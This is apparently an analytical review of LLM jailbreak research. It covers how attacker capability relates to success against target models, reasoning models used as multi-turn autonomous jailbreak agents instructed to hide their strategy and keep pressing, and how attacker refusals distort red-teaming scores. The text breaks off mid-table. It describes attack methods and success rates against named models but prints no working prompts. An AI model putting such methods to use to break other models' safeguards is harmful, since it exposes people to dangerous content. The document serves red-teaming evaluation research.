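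### Adjusting a score for a weak attacker

For a single target, the target's own exam score drops out of any comparison between two attackers. Writing the equation once for each attacker and subtracting leaves

logit(ASR₂) − logit(ASR₁) = k × [logit(attacker 2's score) − logit(attacker 1's score)].

This gives a rough estimate of how often a stronger attacker would have succeeded. If an attacker at 0.40 succeeds on 5% of requests, an attacker at 0.62 would succeed on about 20%, given the median slope. But the slope varies between targets. A slope of 1 would give 11%, and a slope of 2.5 would give 33%. The estimate also assumes that nothing else about the test changes.

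A measured success rate of zero can't be extrapolated directly, because its logit is minus infinity. But an attacker that fails on all 50 requests could still have a long-run success rate as high as 5.8%, at the 95% confidence level. If that attacker has a capability score of 0.40, applying the median slope to this upper limit gives about 23% for an attacker at 0.62. So even when a weak attacker fails on all 50 requests, a stronger one could still succeed on more than a fifth of them.

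The same arithmetic applies when the attacker is fixed and the target varies. The table shows the median curve for targets of increasing capability.

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | ASR, attacker at 0.40 | ASR, attacker at 0.62 | ASR, attacker equal to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 18% | 51% | 31% |
| 0.62 | 9% | 31% | 31% |
| 0.70 | 5% | 20% | 31% |
| 0.80 | 2% | 9% | 31% |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 2% | 31% |

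If a developer releases models at 0.62, 0.80 and 0.90 over a few years, all exactly on the median curve, an evaluator who keeps using an attacker at 0.62 will see the success rate fall from 31% to 9% and then to 2%. The evaluator may well credit better safety training for the drop, but the success rate would stay the same if they upgraded the attacker along with the target.

Both evaluators have learned something true. The newest model is harder for the old attacker to break, so anyone limited to that attacker will succeed less often. But attackers improve too. Panfilov and colleagues warn that increasingly capable open models make existing systems easier to attack, and the curve gives a rough estimate of how much easier. If someone unlocked a new open-weight model at 0.80 and used it against the target at 0.62, the predicted success rate would be 68%, up from 31% when the best attacker only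 matched the target. The 68% is an extrapolation, because no attacker in the grid was that capable.

### Changing the judge inside the attack

More capable attackers may write better jailbreaks, but because the attackers graded their own attempts, they may also succeed more often by better recognizing which attempts worked. If that explained most of the benefit, the trend would have little to do with skill at writing attacks.

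Panfilov and colleagues ran PAIR with two unchanged attackers and varied only the judge that scored the attempts during the attack. ASR@25 stayed nearly constant, but ASR@1 rose as the judges got better.

This is probably because the judge inside the attack helps choose an attempt but does little to improve the attempts themselves. If two of an attacker's 25 attempts at a request would work, the request counts as a success under ASR@25 however the inner judge scored them, because a separate final judge checks all 25. Under ASR@1, the inner judge has to choose the one attempt that counts. Choosing at random would find a working attempt 8% of the time, while a perfect judge would always find one. A better inner judge can therefore raise ASR@1 a great deal even if the attacker writes the same messages.

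The judge's scores also go back to the attacker as feedback, but better feedback made almost no difference to ASR@25. This fits the original PAIR experiments, in which most jailbreaks came before the attacker had received much feedback.

So the trend in ASR@25 probably reflects how well the attackers write. ASR@1 is harder to interpret, because a more capable attacker that grades its own work has an advantage both in writing attempts and in choosing the best one. ASR@1 is still the more relevant score in some settings. For example, a company that suspends accounts after a few suspicious messages may care mainly about whether an attacker's best single attempt can succeed.

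These conclusions rest on only two attackers and one method, and TAP and Crescendo may depend more on the inner judge than PAIR does.

### Trading skill for attempts

A weak attacker could try to make up for its lack of skill by making more attempts. If the 25 attempts were independent and equally likely to work, the three success rates for the target at 0.62 would correspond to chances per attempt of about 0.1%, 0.4% and 1.5%. The attacker at 0.40 would then need about 100 attempts to match the success rate that the attacker at 0.62 reaches in 25, and the attacker at 0.25 would need more than 300. Extra attempts are easy to make, so under these assumptions weak attackers could close the gap.

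The true price is probably higher, because requests differ in difficulty. There is also some evidence that the benefit of repetition depends on how strong the attack is. The Kempner Institute's *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, from a research institute at Harvard, looks at the chance of at least one unsafe reply among k samples from a model. When the adversarial prompt is weak or absent, the share of failures shrinks slowly, roughly as

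C × k^(−ν),

where C and ν are constants. A stronger adversarial prompt adds a second factor:

C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk).

The added factor shrinks exponentially, so after enough samples it dominates. With invented values of 0.2 for ν and 0.02 for μ, if 69% of requests have survived 25 samples, about 60% would survive 50 in the weak case and about 36% in the strong one.

The Kempner Institute ran its experiments with no attack and with two automated attacks, GCG and AutoDAN, but did not test attacker models of different capability. The idea that a weak attacker model behaves like a weak adversarial prompt is a guess. If it does, the gap between weak and strong attackers would widen with the number of attempts over some range, and a comparison at 25 attempts would understate how much safer the target looks against a weak attacker.

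### Where the curve fits badly

Four early Llama models do not follow the trend, and the Llama 2 models in particular are much harder to break than their low capability would suggest. On the median curve, an attacker with a capability score of 0.62 succeeds on 92% of requests against a target with a score of 0.20. For that success rate to be only 20%, the target's curve would need an intercept of about −4.6 instead of −0.79.

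These exceptions show that a target can be robust without being capable, presumably because of how its developer trained it to refuse. They also suggest that the intercept, b, is more useful as a measure of an individual target's robustness than as a constant in a general formula. If two targets have the same exam score and slope but different intercepts, they differ in something other than general capability, and safety training is the obvious candidate. Estimating b from several attackers would make the measure depend less on any one of them.

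Some of the 17% of variation between targets that capability does not explain may be of the same kind. A developer's safety team has some control over where its own model falls relative to the curve, though not over how MMLU-Pro scores relate to jailbreaks in general.

MMLU-Pro stands in for two different abilities. On the attacker's side, it stands for writing persuasive prompts and staying on the goal. On the target's side, it stands for recognising a harmful request under a disguise. There is no particular reason why one unit of exam ability should help the defence exactly as much as it helps the attack, and yet a single gap variable assumes this. A more general equation would be

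logit(ASR) = α × logit(attacker's score) − β × logit(target's score) + c,

and the capability gap is the special case where α and β are equal. A line fitted to one target can't test that assumption, because the target's score is the same at every point on the line. It merely shifts the intercept. The evidence for β has to come from comparing targets with each other. If β were smaller than α, then more capable targets would tend to have higher values of b, and the median curve would exaggerate how much protection capability gives.

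More capable targets also tend to be newer, and newer models have usually had more safety training from developers who had read about earlier jailbreaks. Some of the apparent benefit of capability may therefore come from being trained later. The direct test would be to raise one model's capability while leaving its safety training unchanged, but the researchers did not do this, and it would be hard to do cleanly. The same problem affects attackers to a lesser degree. More capable attackers are typically larger and newer, and their training data may have included more about jailbreaking, which is different from being better at reasoning.

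A weak attacker makes the target look safer than it is, even if newer and larger attackers find more jailbreaks because their training data describes them. Why capable attackers do better becomes important when someone uses the curve to predict which attacks a future model will resist.

### Attackers above 0.62

The largest gap in the evidence is at the top of the scale. The best attacker scored 0.62, so no very capable attacker was tested against a very capable target. The prediction of 31% for two models at 0.90 relies on the assumption that only the difference in their logits matters, not their level. It could easily be wrong in either direction. Very capable targets might recognise almost any jailbreak, or very capable attackers might find approaches that no attacker in the grid could have thought of.

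The curve reaches 50% at a gap of 0.46, which for a target at 0.62 means an attacker at 0.72. No attacker in the grid was strong enough to reach 50% against the median target at the level of the best attackers. The upper half of the S-curve comes only from attacks on weaker targets.

MMLU-Pro also becomes a poor measure of capability near the top of its scale. At a score of 0.50, one percentage point moves the logit by 0.04, and at 0.90 it moves it by 0.11. Two laboratories that test the same model with slightly different instructions could easily get 0.90 and 0.92. If that model is the target and the attacker scores 0.90, the difference alone would change the predicted success rate from 31% to 23%. At the bottom of the scale, a model that guesses blindly still scores 0.10, which the formula counts as a small amount of real ability.

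Some newer attacks don't have a single capability score. Wen and colleagues, for instance, split the attacker's job between a strong planner and a much weaker writer, but the equation takes only one attacker score. Using the planner's score would give a much smaller capability gap than using the writer's, and the grid provides no basis for choosing between them.

An extension would need several unlocked attackers at 0.80 or above and both weaker and stronger targets, preferably scored on a harder exam than MMLU-Pro. It would be strong evidence against the curve if the success rate stayed near zero for evenly matched models at the top of the scale, or if strong new attackers did no better than the old ones at 0.62.

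### The forecast for human red-teamers

Human red-teamers also vary in ability, but they don't improve as quickly as models do. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that attackers of fixed capability, such as humans, may become ineffective against future models. In their abstract, they call this a weak-to-strong problem, in which testers are less capable than the system they test. If they are right, a company that relies on human testers will find fewer jailbreaks over time and may believe that its models have become safe.

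Applying the curve to people requires assigning a person an MMLU-Pro score, and the forecast depends heavily on the score chosen. The table uses three hypothetical scores and the median curve.

| Assumed score of the human | Target at 0.80 | Target at 0.90 | Target at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 15% | 4% | 1% |
| 0.80 | 31% | 10% | 3% |
| 0.90 | 65% | 31% | 11% |

The direction is the same in every row, but against a target at 0.90, human attackers could succeed on almost no requests or on almost a third of them. It isn't clear which row is right. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, and hardly anyone would do well in all of them, so a specialist might score poorly overall and still be very good at getting a model to discuss their own field. A skilled jailbreaker also has experience with particular models, which the exam doesn't measure.

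The grid included no human attackers, so the forecast extends a relationship between language models to people. Earlier evidence on people is limited. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe et al., 2025) cites a 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues, which found that larger models withstood human red-teamers better. That finding agrees with the forecast, but Howe and colleagues point out that the study covered only three model sizes, which makes a clear trend difficult to identify.

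The word "fixed" is also open to question. People who look for jailbreaks publish what they find, and others build on it. One person can work on a single request for days, whereas the attackers in the grid had 25 attempts. Howe and colleagues note that automated attacks become stronger with more compute, through either more iterations or a larger attacking model, and a person can use both. Someone who directs an unlocked model, reads its failed attempts and suggests the next approach isn't an attacker of fixed capability, because the pair becomes more capable whenever a better open model comes out.

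The forecast is more convincing for the narrower case of a person who types prompts by hand for an hour or two without help from a model. Many companies have relied on sessions like that. A developer could check the forecast by giving the same testers the same requests and the same amount of time against an older model and a newer one, without telling them which model was which. If the testers succeeded less often against the newer model, they might have been outmatched, or that model might have better safety training. Running a strong attacker model on both targets would help distinguish these explanations, because if the testers were outmatched, there would still be jailbreaks for the stronger attacker to find.

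## Four reasoning models in the attacker's role

Panfilov and colleagues removed their attackers' refusals before testing. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) used four off-the-shelf models as attackers and left their safety training in place. Three of them jailbroke at least one target on most of the test requests. The fourth, Qwen3 235B, succeeded on very few, although its general benchmark scores are close to those of the others.

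All four are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they reply. The target receives only the reply, so the attacker's planning stays hidden from it. The preprint came out in August 2025, and Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) published the study in *Nature Communications* under the same title, with the same attackers and headline rate. Every model in the study dates from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the rates describe that generation rather than current systems.

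### Design

Every attacker received the same written instructions, with one harmful request inserted per conversation. The instructions were to keep its strategy secret, not to refuse once the target complied, and to keep asking for more detail. Each conversation opened with a neutral greeting and ran for ten turns, and the target received the whole history. Four attackers, nine targets and 70 requests gave 2,520 conversations and 25,200 target replies.

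The nine targets were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 30B. The requests cover seven categories, including cybercrime, weapons and self-harm, with ten in each. Grok 3 generated them and the researchers checked them by hand. They decided against AdvBench because many of its items seemed redundant or made no sense.

Three judges (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3) gave each reply a harm score from 0 to 5. A 5 was meant only for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. The judges agreed well on the general level of harm, with an average intraclass correlation of 0.88, but their average Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.52. The kappa probably refers to exact scores. If so, it is the more relevant figure, because the main results count only replies with the maximum score.

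Gemini 2.5 Flash was an attacker, a target and a judge, while Grok 3 wrote the requests and was a target and a judge. These overlapping roles could bias a close comparison, but they could hardly explain the difference between Qwen3 and the other attackers.

### What the 97% counts

Hagendorff and colleagues report an overall attack success rate of 97.14% "across all model combinations". This means that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 pairs of attacker and target produced a reply with the maximum harm score. The figure is not an average over the pairs, although the phrase suggests one.

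The table shows the results for each attacker. The percentages in the last column are out of 6,300 replies per attacker, the total if every conversation ran for all ten turns.

| Attacker | Requests reaching maximum harm | 95% interval | Mean harm score over all turns | Refusals by targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 70 (90%) | 80.77–95.07% | 1.85 | 1,236 (20%) |
| Grok 3 Mini | 61 of 70 (87.14%) | 77.34–93.09% | 2.19 | 1,014 (16%) |
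| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 of 70 (71.43%) | 59.95–80.68% | 1.70 | 801 (13%) |
| Qwen3 235B | 9 of 70 (12.86%) | 6.91–22.66% | 0.55 | 2,003 (32%) |

These rates also seem to be pooled across the nine targets. Their intervals are as wide as 70 observations would give, whereas an average over the targets would use 630 conversations. DeepSeek-R1's 90% therefore means that at least one target gave it a maximum-harm reply on 63 of the 70 requests. DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini differ by two requests, which is too few to rank them.

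Each target's rate is also pooled across the four attackers. The rates are 2.86% for Claude 4 Sonnet, 32.86% for Llama 3.1 70B, 34.29% for o4-mini, 61.43% for GPT-4o, 71.43% for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B, and 90% for DeepSeek-V3.

The pooled totals imply that the true average success rate per conversation is between 10% and 45%, far below 97%. GPT-4o, for example, gave a maximum-harm reply on 43 requests to at least one attacker, so no single attacker can have broken more than 43 requests on it. Qwen3 broke nine requests in all, so it can't have broken more than nine on any target. Adding up the limits for all 36 pairs of attacker and target, and allowing 50 requests each for Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick, gives at most 1,124 successful conversations out of 2,520, or 45%. The same totals require at least 255, or 10%. For DeepSeek-R1 alone, the upper limit is 56%.

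An appendix on scoring scales allows a tighter limit for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It reports that 3.1% of replies reached the maximum score, and its test statistic fits a sample of 6,300, the number of replies Gemini received as an attacker. About 195 replies therefore reached the maximum, so at most about 195 of Gemini's 630 conversations (31%) can have succeeded, compared with its pooled rate of 71.43%.

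A pooled rate is still reasonable for estimating the risk from someone who wants a particular piece of harmful information and doesn't care which model provides it, since that person can try all nine targets and stop at the first success. But a developer who wants to know how well its own model resists jailbreaks needs the rate for that model, preferably broken down by attacker.

### The direct-request control

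The researchers also put each request to each target directly, without an attacker. Average harm was low. DeepSeek-V3 gave the most maximum-harm replies in this test, on 4.28% of requests (three of 70), compared with 90% with the four attackers.

However, besides having no attacker, the control gave each target only one reply per request, while the main experiment gave it 40 (four attackers with ten turns each). Repetition alone can raise a success rate considerably, as Chouldechova and colleagues found with Llama 2.

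Qwen3 received as many replies as the other attackers, yet only nine requests reached the maximum, so the number of replies can't by itself explain DeepSeek-R1's 63. This comparison isn't a perfect substitute for a repeated control, because many of Qwen3's conversations moved to safe topics and gave the target no chance to fail. Sending each request directly 40 times would be a better test.

It isn't clear that Qwen3 did better than no attacker at all. In the control, no target gave a maximum-harm reply to more than three requests, so pooling the control over all nine targets would give between three and 27 broken requests. Qwen3 broke nine requests, which is within that range.

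### Role confusion and disclosed plans

Hagendorff and colleagues give two main reasons for Qwen3's failures. It often revealed its tactics to the target despite instructions not to, for instance by listing the questions it intended to ask. The target could then recognise the attack and refuse. Qwen3 also frequently misread its objective and tried to prevent a jailbreak instead of carrying one out. This role confusion differs from drifting off the goal, because the attacker may still be thinking about the jailbreak. When it happened, the conversation turned to safe topics and the harm score stopped rising.

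The set-up makes this mistake easy. Developers train chat models to answer a user, but an attacker must play the user while still producing its messages as an assistant. The target's opening message is an ordinary offer of help. In the study's example conversation, Grok 3 Mini's private reasoning refers to the target as "the user" and "the human" and gives conflicting counts of the turns used. The model still keeps to the attacker's role, so some confusion about the format need not ruin an attack.

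In the two-probability model, role confusion lowers e, the chance of a valid attempt, while a disclosed plan mainly lowers s, the chance that a valid attempt succeeds. Neither is a refusal by the attacker, so an evaluator who counted only refusals could conclude that Qwen3 was a fully compliant attacker and that the targets had resisted its attacks.

The targets refused Qwen3 more often than they refused any other attacker, as one would expect if it gave its plans away. But about two thirds of their replies to Qwen3 weren't refusals, and the average harm score was still only 0.55, so in much of the test the targets were having harmless conversations.

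Gemini 2.5 Flash drew the fewest refusals of the four but had a lower success rate than DeepSeek-R1 or Grok 3 Mini. This may be partly because it often stopped asking for anything a target would refuse.

### Attackers that stop early

DeepSeek-R1 usually stopped seeking harmful information after it succeeded. Sometimes it recognised that the target had given harmful information, cited ethical or safety concerns, and withdrew. At other times it began to summarise the target's answers instead of asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to treat the first harmful answer as sufficient, thank the target and ask no further questions. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail, as its instructions required.

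Early stopping affects the average harm score much more than the maximum. Suppose a conversation scores 0, 1, 3 and 5 on its first four turns. The average is 0.9 if the attacker then withdraws and the remaining six replies score 0, but 3.9 if it persists and they all score 5. The maximum is 5 in both cases. This probably explains why Grok 3 Mini has the highest average score even though DeepSeek-R1 reached the maximum on slightly more requests.

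Stopping too early can also lower the headline rate. A reply scored 4 may contain plainly prohibited material without enough detail for a 5. An attacker that stops there gets no credit, even though a follow-up question might have produced a 5 on the next turn. Hagendorff and colleagues say that Gemini's early withdrawal typically kept its conversations from reaching the maximum. A different scoring rule would therefore have narrowed the gap between Gemini and Grok 3 Mini without any change in their behaviour. When the researchers rescored Gemini's conversations on a more lenient scale from another study, the share of replies at the maximum rose from 3.1% to 5.7%.

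The effect of an attacker's refusal on the measured success rate also depends on when it occurs. If DeepSeek-R1 refuses after the target has produced a maximum-harm reply, the attack has already succeeded, so the refusal doesn't lower the success rate. A refusal on the first turn, however, may mean that the target is never attacked. An evaluator who corrects a score for refusals needs to separate these cases, because counting every refusal as a lost attempt would make the correction too large.

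The ten-turn limit may also have affected the attackers unequally. All except Grok 3 Mini reached their highest average harm score before the tenth turn. Longer conversations would probably have helped Grok 3 Mini most, and might have put it ahead of DeepSeek-R1 on the headline measure as well.

### The same targets under different attackers

For each pair of attacker and target, the paper's Appendix F takes the highest harm score in each of 70 conversations, on a six-point scale, and averages them. With DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Grok 3 Mini as the attacker, this average is often above 4.5 for targets such as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. With Qwen3 as the attacker, it rarely exceeds 2 for any target. GPT-4o can therefore look almost completely vulnerable or fairly safe, depending on the attacker.

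Qwen3 reached the maximum on nine requests across all targets combined, so an evaluator who had only Qwen3 would have reported that every target resisted at least 87% of the requests. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 4 Sonnet, whose pooled rates are 87 percentage points apart, could have differed by at most 13 points in this test. It might still have identified the most vulnerable target, but it would have had little chance of ranking the middle targets correctly.

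Claude 4 Sonnet keeps its place in the order of targets in Appendix F, with strong resistance to all the attackers. There is weaker evidence that the order of the other targets depends on the attacker. DeepSeek-V3 has the highest pooled rate, while the researchers single out GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 as the targets on which DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini reached particularly high peaks. But average peaks and pooled shares of requests can rank the same targets differently, even if the targets' relative difficulty is the same for every attacker. In four of the 36 pairs, the attacker and target also come from the same developer, which could affect individual places in the order.

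Sending the requests directly ranks the targets in yet another order. Claude 4 Sonnet had the third-highest average harm score in this control (0.46, behind Grok 3 at 0.56 and DeepSeek-V3 at 0.52), although it was by far the most resistant target in the conversations. These averages are too close to support a ranking from 70 requests, but the result is still a reason not to substitute direct requests for an attack.

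### Whether ability explains Qwen3's result

If Qwen3 were much less capable than the other attackers, its failure would fit the trend from the 22-attacker grid. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists all four models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

| Attacker | Capabilities index | Interval | Requests reaching maximum harm |
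|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Mini | 140.7 | 137.3–142.8 | 87.14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | 139.7 | 133.8–141.6 | 71.43% |
| Qwen3 235B | 139.3 | 133.6–141.5 | 12.86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 139.3 | 135.2–141.2 | 90% |

Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 have nearly the same score. Hagendorff and colleagues cite the paper on R1's January release, but even if they ran the May update, its score of 141.7 is only 2.4 points above Qwen3's, and the intervals overlap. Qwen3 scores about ten points above GPT-4o but usually failed to jailbreak it.

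Other tests disagree about which of the two models is better. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that Qwen3 235B surpasses DeepSeek-R1 overall, but this comparison deserves some caution because Alibaba's Qwen team was evaluating its own model. *Encyclo-K* (2025), a test of knowledge across academic fields, puts DeepSeek-R1 ahead by 48.99 to 43.25. That difference is real, but not nearly large enough to explain the gap in their attack success. On the capability-gap curve, it would lower a 90% attack success rate to between 80% and 86%, depending on how one accounts for the pooling of targets.

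General ability therefore can't account for most of the gap, but a more specific weakness might. To attack another model over ten turns, a model must follow detailed instructions, keep its plan private and stay in the attacker's role, and a knowledge exam tests little of this. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) found that the original Qwen3 235B did worse on multi-step practical tasks than Qwen2.5 72B, an older model that scores about ten points lower on Epoch's index. This fits Hagendorff and colleagues' appendix, which attributes Qwen3's flat results to ineffective strategies or poor instruction-following.

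But the comparison with Qwen2.5 used Qwen3 with its reasoning mode switched off, whereas Hagendorff and colleagues describe their attacker as a reasoning model. If Qwen3's reasoning was also off in the jailbreak test, the model had nowhere to plan privately, which could explain why its plans appeared in its messages. The researchers could easily check this, because the logs should show whether the model produced any reasoning.

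The similar scores also weaken Hagendorff and colleagues' broader claim of an "alignment regression", in which models become better at undermining other models' safety training as their reasoning improves. Four attackers of nearly equal ability can't establish such a trend, and the study has no attacker without reasoning for comparison. Panfilov and colleagues offer better evidence that capable models make stronger attackers, although their grid doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

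### Skill, willingness and role-following

The design can't show whether safety training caused Qwen3's failures. When Qwen3 switched to preventing a jailbreak, its training may have made it avoid a harmful goal, or it may have mistaken its role in the conversation, which could also happen with a harmless goal. The messages could look the same either way. Disclosing its plan looks more like a failure of skill or instruction-following, but safety training could plausibly cause that too.

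The role of safety training is clearer for DeepSeek-R1, because it cited ethical or safety constraints when it withdrew. But the study doesn't show how much this reluctance lowered its success rate. DeepSeek-R1 reached the maximum on 63 of 70 requests, so removing its safety training could have raised the pooled rate by at most seven requests out of 70. Its success rate on individual targets could have risen much more, particularly on resistant ones such as o4-mini.

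The study shows that safety training doesn't necessarily stop a model from attacking others. Three of the four attackers accepted the role and often succeeded, whereas GPT-4 mostly refused it in Owiredu-Ashley's preliminary experiments. But no model from OpenAI or Anthropic served as an attacker here, so the result is weak evidence of how often safety-trained models in general would accept the role. Hagendorff and colleagues also refined their instructions through extensive pretesting, and if most of it involved one or two attackers, the final version may suit those attackers best. Qwen3 might have done better with different instructions.

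The study did not compare the same attacker with and without its safety training. If a version of Qwen3 without refusals succeeded on 60 of the 70 requests under the same instructions, safety training would be the likely cause of the original result. If it still succeeded on about nine, the cause would be limited skill or a poor grasp of the role.

A harmless version of the task would help distinguish trouble following the role from reluctance. The evaluator could tell the target to keep an innocuous word secret and give each attacker ten turns to obtain it. If Qwen3 still switched sides or announced its plan, safety training would be an unlikely explanation. If it played the role competently and failed only when the goal was harmful, its low jailbreak score would look much more like reluctance.

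## Attacker refusals counted turn by turn

An outright refusal contains no attack, so it is easier to recognise than the failures of Qwen3, which sometimes switched sides or revealed its plan. Even so, Owiredu-Ashley calls attacker refusals an underreported confound. His study, ADVERSA, logs each one, so readers can work out how far refusals could have changed the results.

The attacker was a version of Llama-3.1-70B fine-tuned for the study, because GPT-4 had refused about 85% of the time in preliminary experiments. The targets were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Each faced the same five objectives, with one conversation of up to ten rounds for each objective. The same three models also judged every reply on a scale from 1 to 5. A conversation ended and counted as a jailbreak once at least two judges scored a reply 4 or higher. If the attacker refused, the system flagged the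 round, sent nothing to the target and went on to the next round.

The fine-tuned attacker refused three times in 115 rounds (2.6%). GPT-4's refusal rate was much higher, at 85%, but the two figures come from different models and tests, and the number of requests behind the GPT-4 figure is not given.

### How many turns Gemini missed

All three refusals happened in conversations with Gemini. Gemini had five conversations of up to ten turns each, so the refusals took up 3 of 50 possible attack turns, or 6%. Owiredu-Ashley writes that they took up 3 of "10 possible attack turns", which would be 30%, but ten is the limit for a single conversation. Multiplying his averages for rounds completed (6.4 for Claude, 8.2 for Gemini and 8.4 for GPT-5.2) by five gives the correct totals of 32, 41 and 42.

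| Target | Conversations jailbroken | Rounds | Refused by the attacker | Attacks received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 of 5 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 5 | 41 | 3 | 38 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 of 5 | 42 | 0 | 42 |

Gemini therefore lost 3 of 41 rounds, or about 7%. The 41 includes the refused rounds, since each judge scored about 112 replies, which is the total of 115 rounds minus the three with no reply to score.

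Gemini received fewer attacks than GPT-5.2 but more than Claude, although the paper also says that it faced less attack than the other targets. Claude's total was lower because two of its conversations ended in a jailbreak on the first round. Conversations without a jailbreak give a better comparison. Claude received all 30 planned attacks in its three, and Gemini received 37 of 40 in its four.

It is unclear why the attacker refused only with Gemini. Owiredu-Ashley suggests that the wording of Gemini's refusals may have triggered what remained of the attacker's safety training. If so, a target could get a better score by refusing in a style that makes the attacker refuse too. But three refusals are very little evidence for this. If refusals occurred in random rounds, all three would involve the same target about one time in nine. Two of the three also came from a single conversation, which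 makes the coincidence even less surprising.

The refusals also all occurred on the two objectives that involve malicious code, including two on the same objective. These objectives took up 51 of the 115 rounds, so this too could easily be chance. The pattern would matter more if it held up in a larger test.

### Limits on what the lost turns could have changed

A worst-case calculation shows how much the refusals could have affected a score. Let n be the number of conversations, S the number that ended in a jailbreak, and R the number that failed and included at least one refused turn. If a fully willing attacker would still have failed in all R of those conversations, the success rate stays at S/n. If it would have succeeded in all of them, the rate rises to (S + R)/n. Therefore

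S/n ≤ success rate without refusals ≤ (S + R)/n.

For Gemini, n is 5, S is 1 and R is 2, so the range is 20% to 60%. Claude's rate is 40%, so Gemini could be anywhere from half to one and a half times as vulnerable as Claude in this test. We can't tell from the study which model is safer.

This does not account for sampling error, which is very large with five conversations. The 95% confidence interval is about 4% to 62% for a result of 1 in 5, and about 23% to 88% for 3 in 5. With both sources of uncertainty combined, Gemini's rate under this attacker could be anywhere from 4% to 88%. Claude's interval runs from 12% to 77% even with no attacker refusals.

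The attacker refused on only 7% of Gemini's rounds, yet the worst-case range is 40 percentage points wide, because its width depends on how many failed conversations include a refusal, not on the total number of refusals. One refusal in each of Gemini's four failed conversations would have widened the range to 20% to 100%. With an attacker as reluctant as GPT-4, nearly every failed ten-round conversation would include a refusal, and we could learn almost nothing from the calculation.

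The upper limit is also rather unlikely. Across the study, 4 of 112 attacks produced a jailbreak, or 3.6%. If the three lost turns had succeeded at that rate, they would have added about 0.1 jailbreaks on average, and Gemini's expected rate would rise only from 20% to 22%. The increase would be larger if the attacker refused on opening turns, because three of the four jailbreaks came on the first round. About one opening attack in five succeeded, so losing the opening turn in both conversations would put Gemini's expected rate at about 28%. One of the affected objectives had produced a first-round jailbreak of Claude, which makes a lost opening turn there more likely to have hidden a success. The logs flag the refused rounds, so a reader can check which estimate applies.

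A lost turn may matter more in attacks that build up gradually. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen et al., 2026) took successful conversations, deleted one exchange before the final message, and had the target answer that message again. The new answer was safe in 47.1% of cases. This probably overstates the effect of an attacker's refusal, since a real attacker would adapt its later messages to the gap. Some of the new answers might also have been safe with nothing deleted, because a target's replies vary between samples.

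The simplest remedy is to run the affected conversations again. The whole ADVERSA experiment took 65 minutes, so repeating two conversations several times would have taken little time, and the results would have been more informative than the worst-case range.

### When the refusal itself goes to the target

Unlike ADVERSA, the test system in *MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026) had no way to detect attacker refusals, which were far more frequent than in ADVERSA. The study turns 466 medical safety questions, such as one about an unsafe treatment, into four-turn conversations. The original question is turn 1, and an attacker model writes the other three turns. A judge scores each reply from 1 to 5 and counts scores of 3 or more as unsafe.

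As the attacker, GPT-4o-mini never refused in 1,398 turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused on 438 of 1,398 turns (31%), although its instructions described it as a red-teaming researcher. Its refusal rate rose from 7.9% on turn 2 to 53.9% on turn 4, so an evaluator who had tried it only on short conversations would have thought it a fairly reliable attacker.

The system sent each attacker refusal to the target as if it were the next attack and scored the target's answer as an ordinary turn. The table shows the results with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both attacker and target. The last two columns assume that the target never gave an unsafe answer to a refusal. The range comes from adding every refused turn to the unsafe total, as in the calculation for Gemini.

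| Turn | Attacker refusals | Unsafe replies as scored | Range with a willing attacker | Unsafe replies without refused turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 of 466 (7.9%) | 49.4% | 49–57% | 54% |
| 3 | 150 of 466 (32.2%) | 27.7% | 28–60% | 41% |
| 4 | 251 of 466 (53.9%) | 33.7% | 34–88% | 73% |

The scored unsafe rate falls after turn 2, but the ranges for the later turns are so wide that the actual rate could equally well have kept rising. Sheoran and Hao accept only turn 2 as a valid measurement for this pair, and even that figure could be eight points too low.

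Sending the attacker's refusal to the target can distort the results more than skipping the turn. In one refusal in the study, the attacker told the target that someone had asked for help manipulating an AI. That message stays in the target's history for the rest of the conversation and may well make the target more likely to refuse later messages, so even the turns on which the attacker does write an attack are no longer a clean test. The ranges in the table can't account for this because they treat each turn separately.

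The comparison with GPT-4o-mini suggests that refusal rate alone is a poor basis for choosing an attacker. Against the same Claude target, GPT-4o-mini got unsafe replies in 28.3% of conversations at turn 2 and 4.1% at turn 4, both well below the figures for the Claude attacker, which kept refusing. Sheoran and Hao found that about half of GPT-4o-mini's turn-2 messages were generic restatements with no real strategy. An attacker that never refuses can therefore make a target look much safer than a more skilful attacker that does refuse. The Claude attacker was also the same model as its target, which may have affected its success.

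### Leaving refused turns out

Dropping the refused turns and calculating the success rate from the rest is fair only if the attacker refuses at random. The attacker is more likely to refuse the most serious requests, because its safety training covers those most heavily, so the remaining requests are not a fair sample of the benchmark.

Suppose a benchmark has 50 mild requests and 50 grave ones, and the attacker refuses 10% of the mild requests and 90% of the grave ones. The attacker then attempts 45 mild requests and 5 grave ones. The table gives two hypothetical targets. An attacker that never refused would break each of them on 35% of requests.

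| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on mild requests | 60% | 20% |
| Success on grave requests | 10% | 50% |
| Rate with a fully willing attacker | 35% | 35% |
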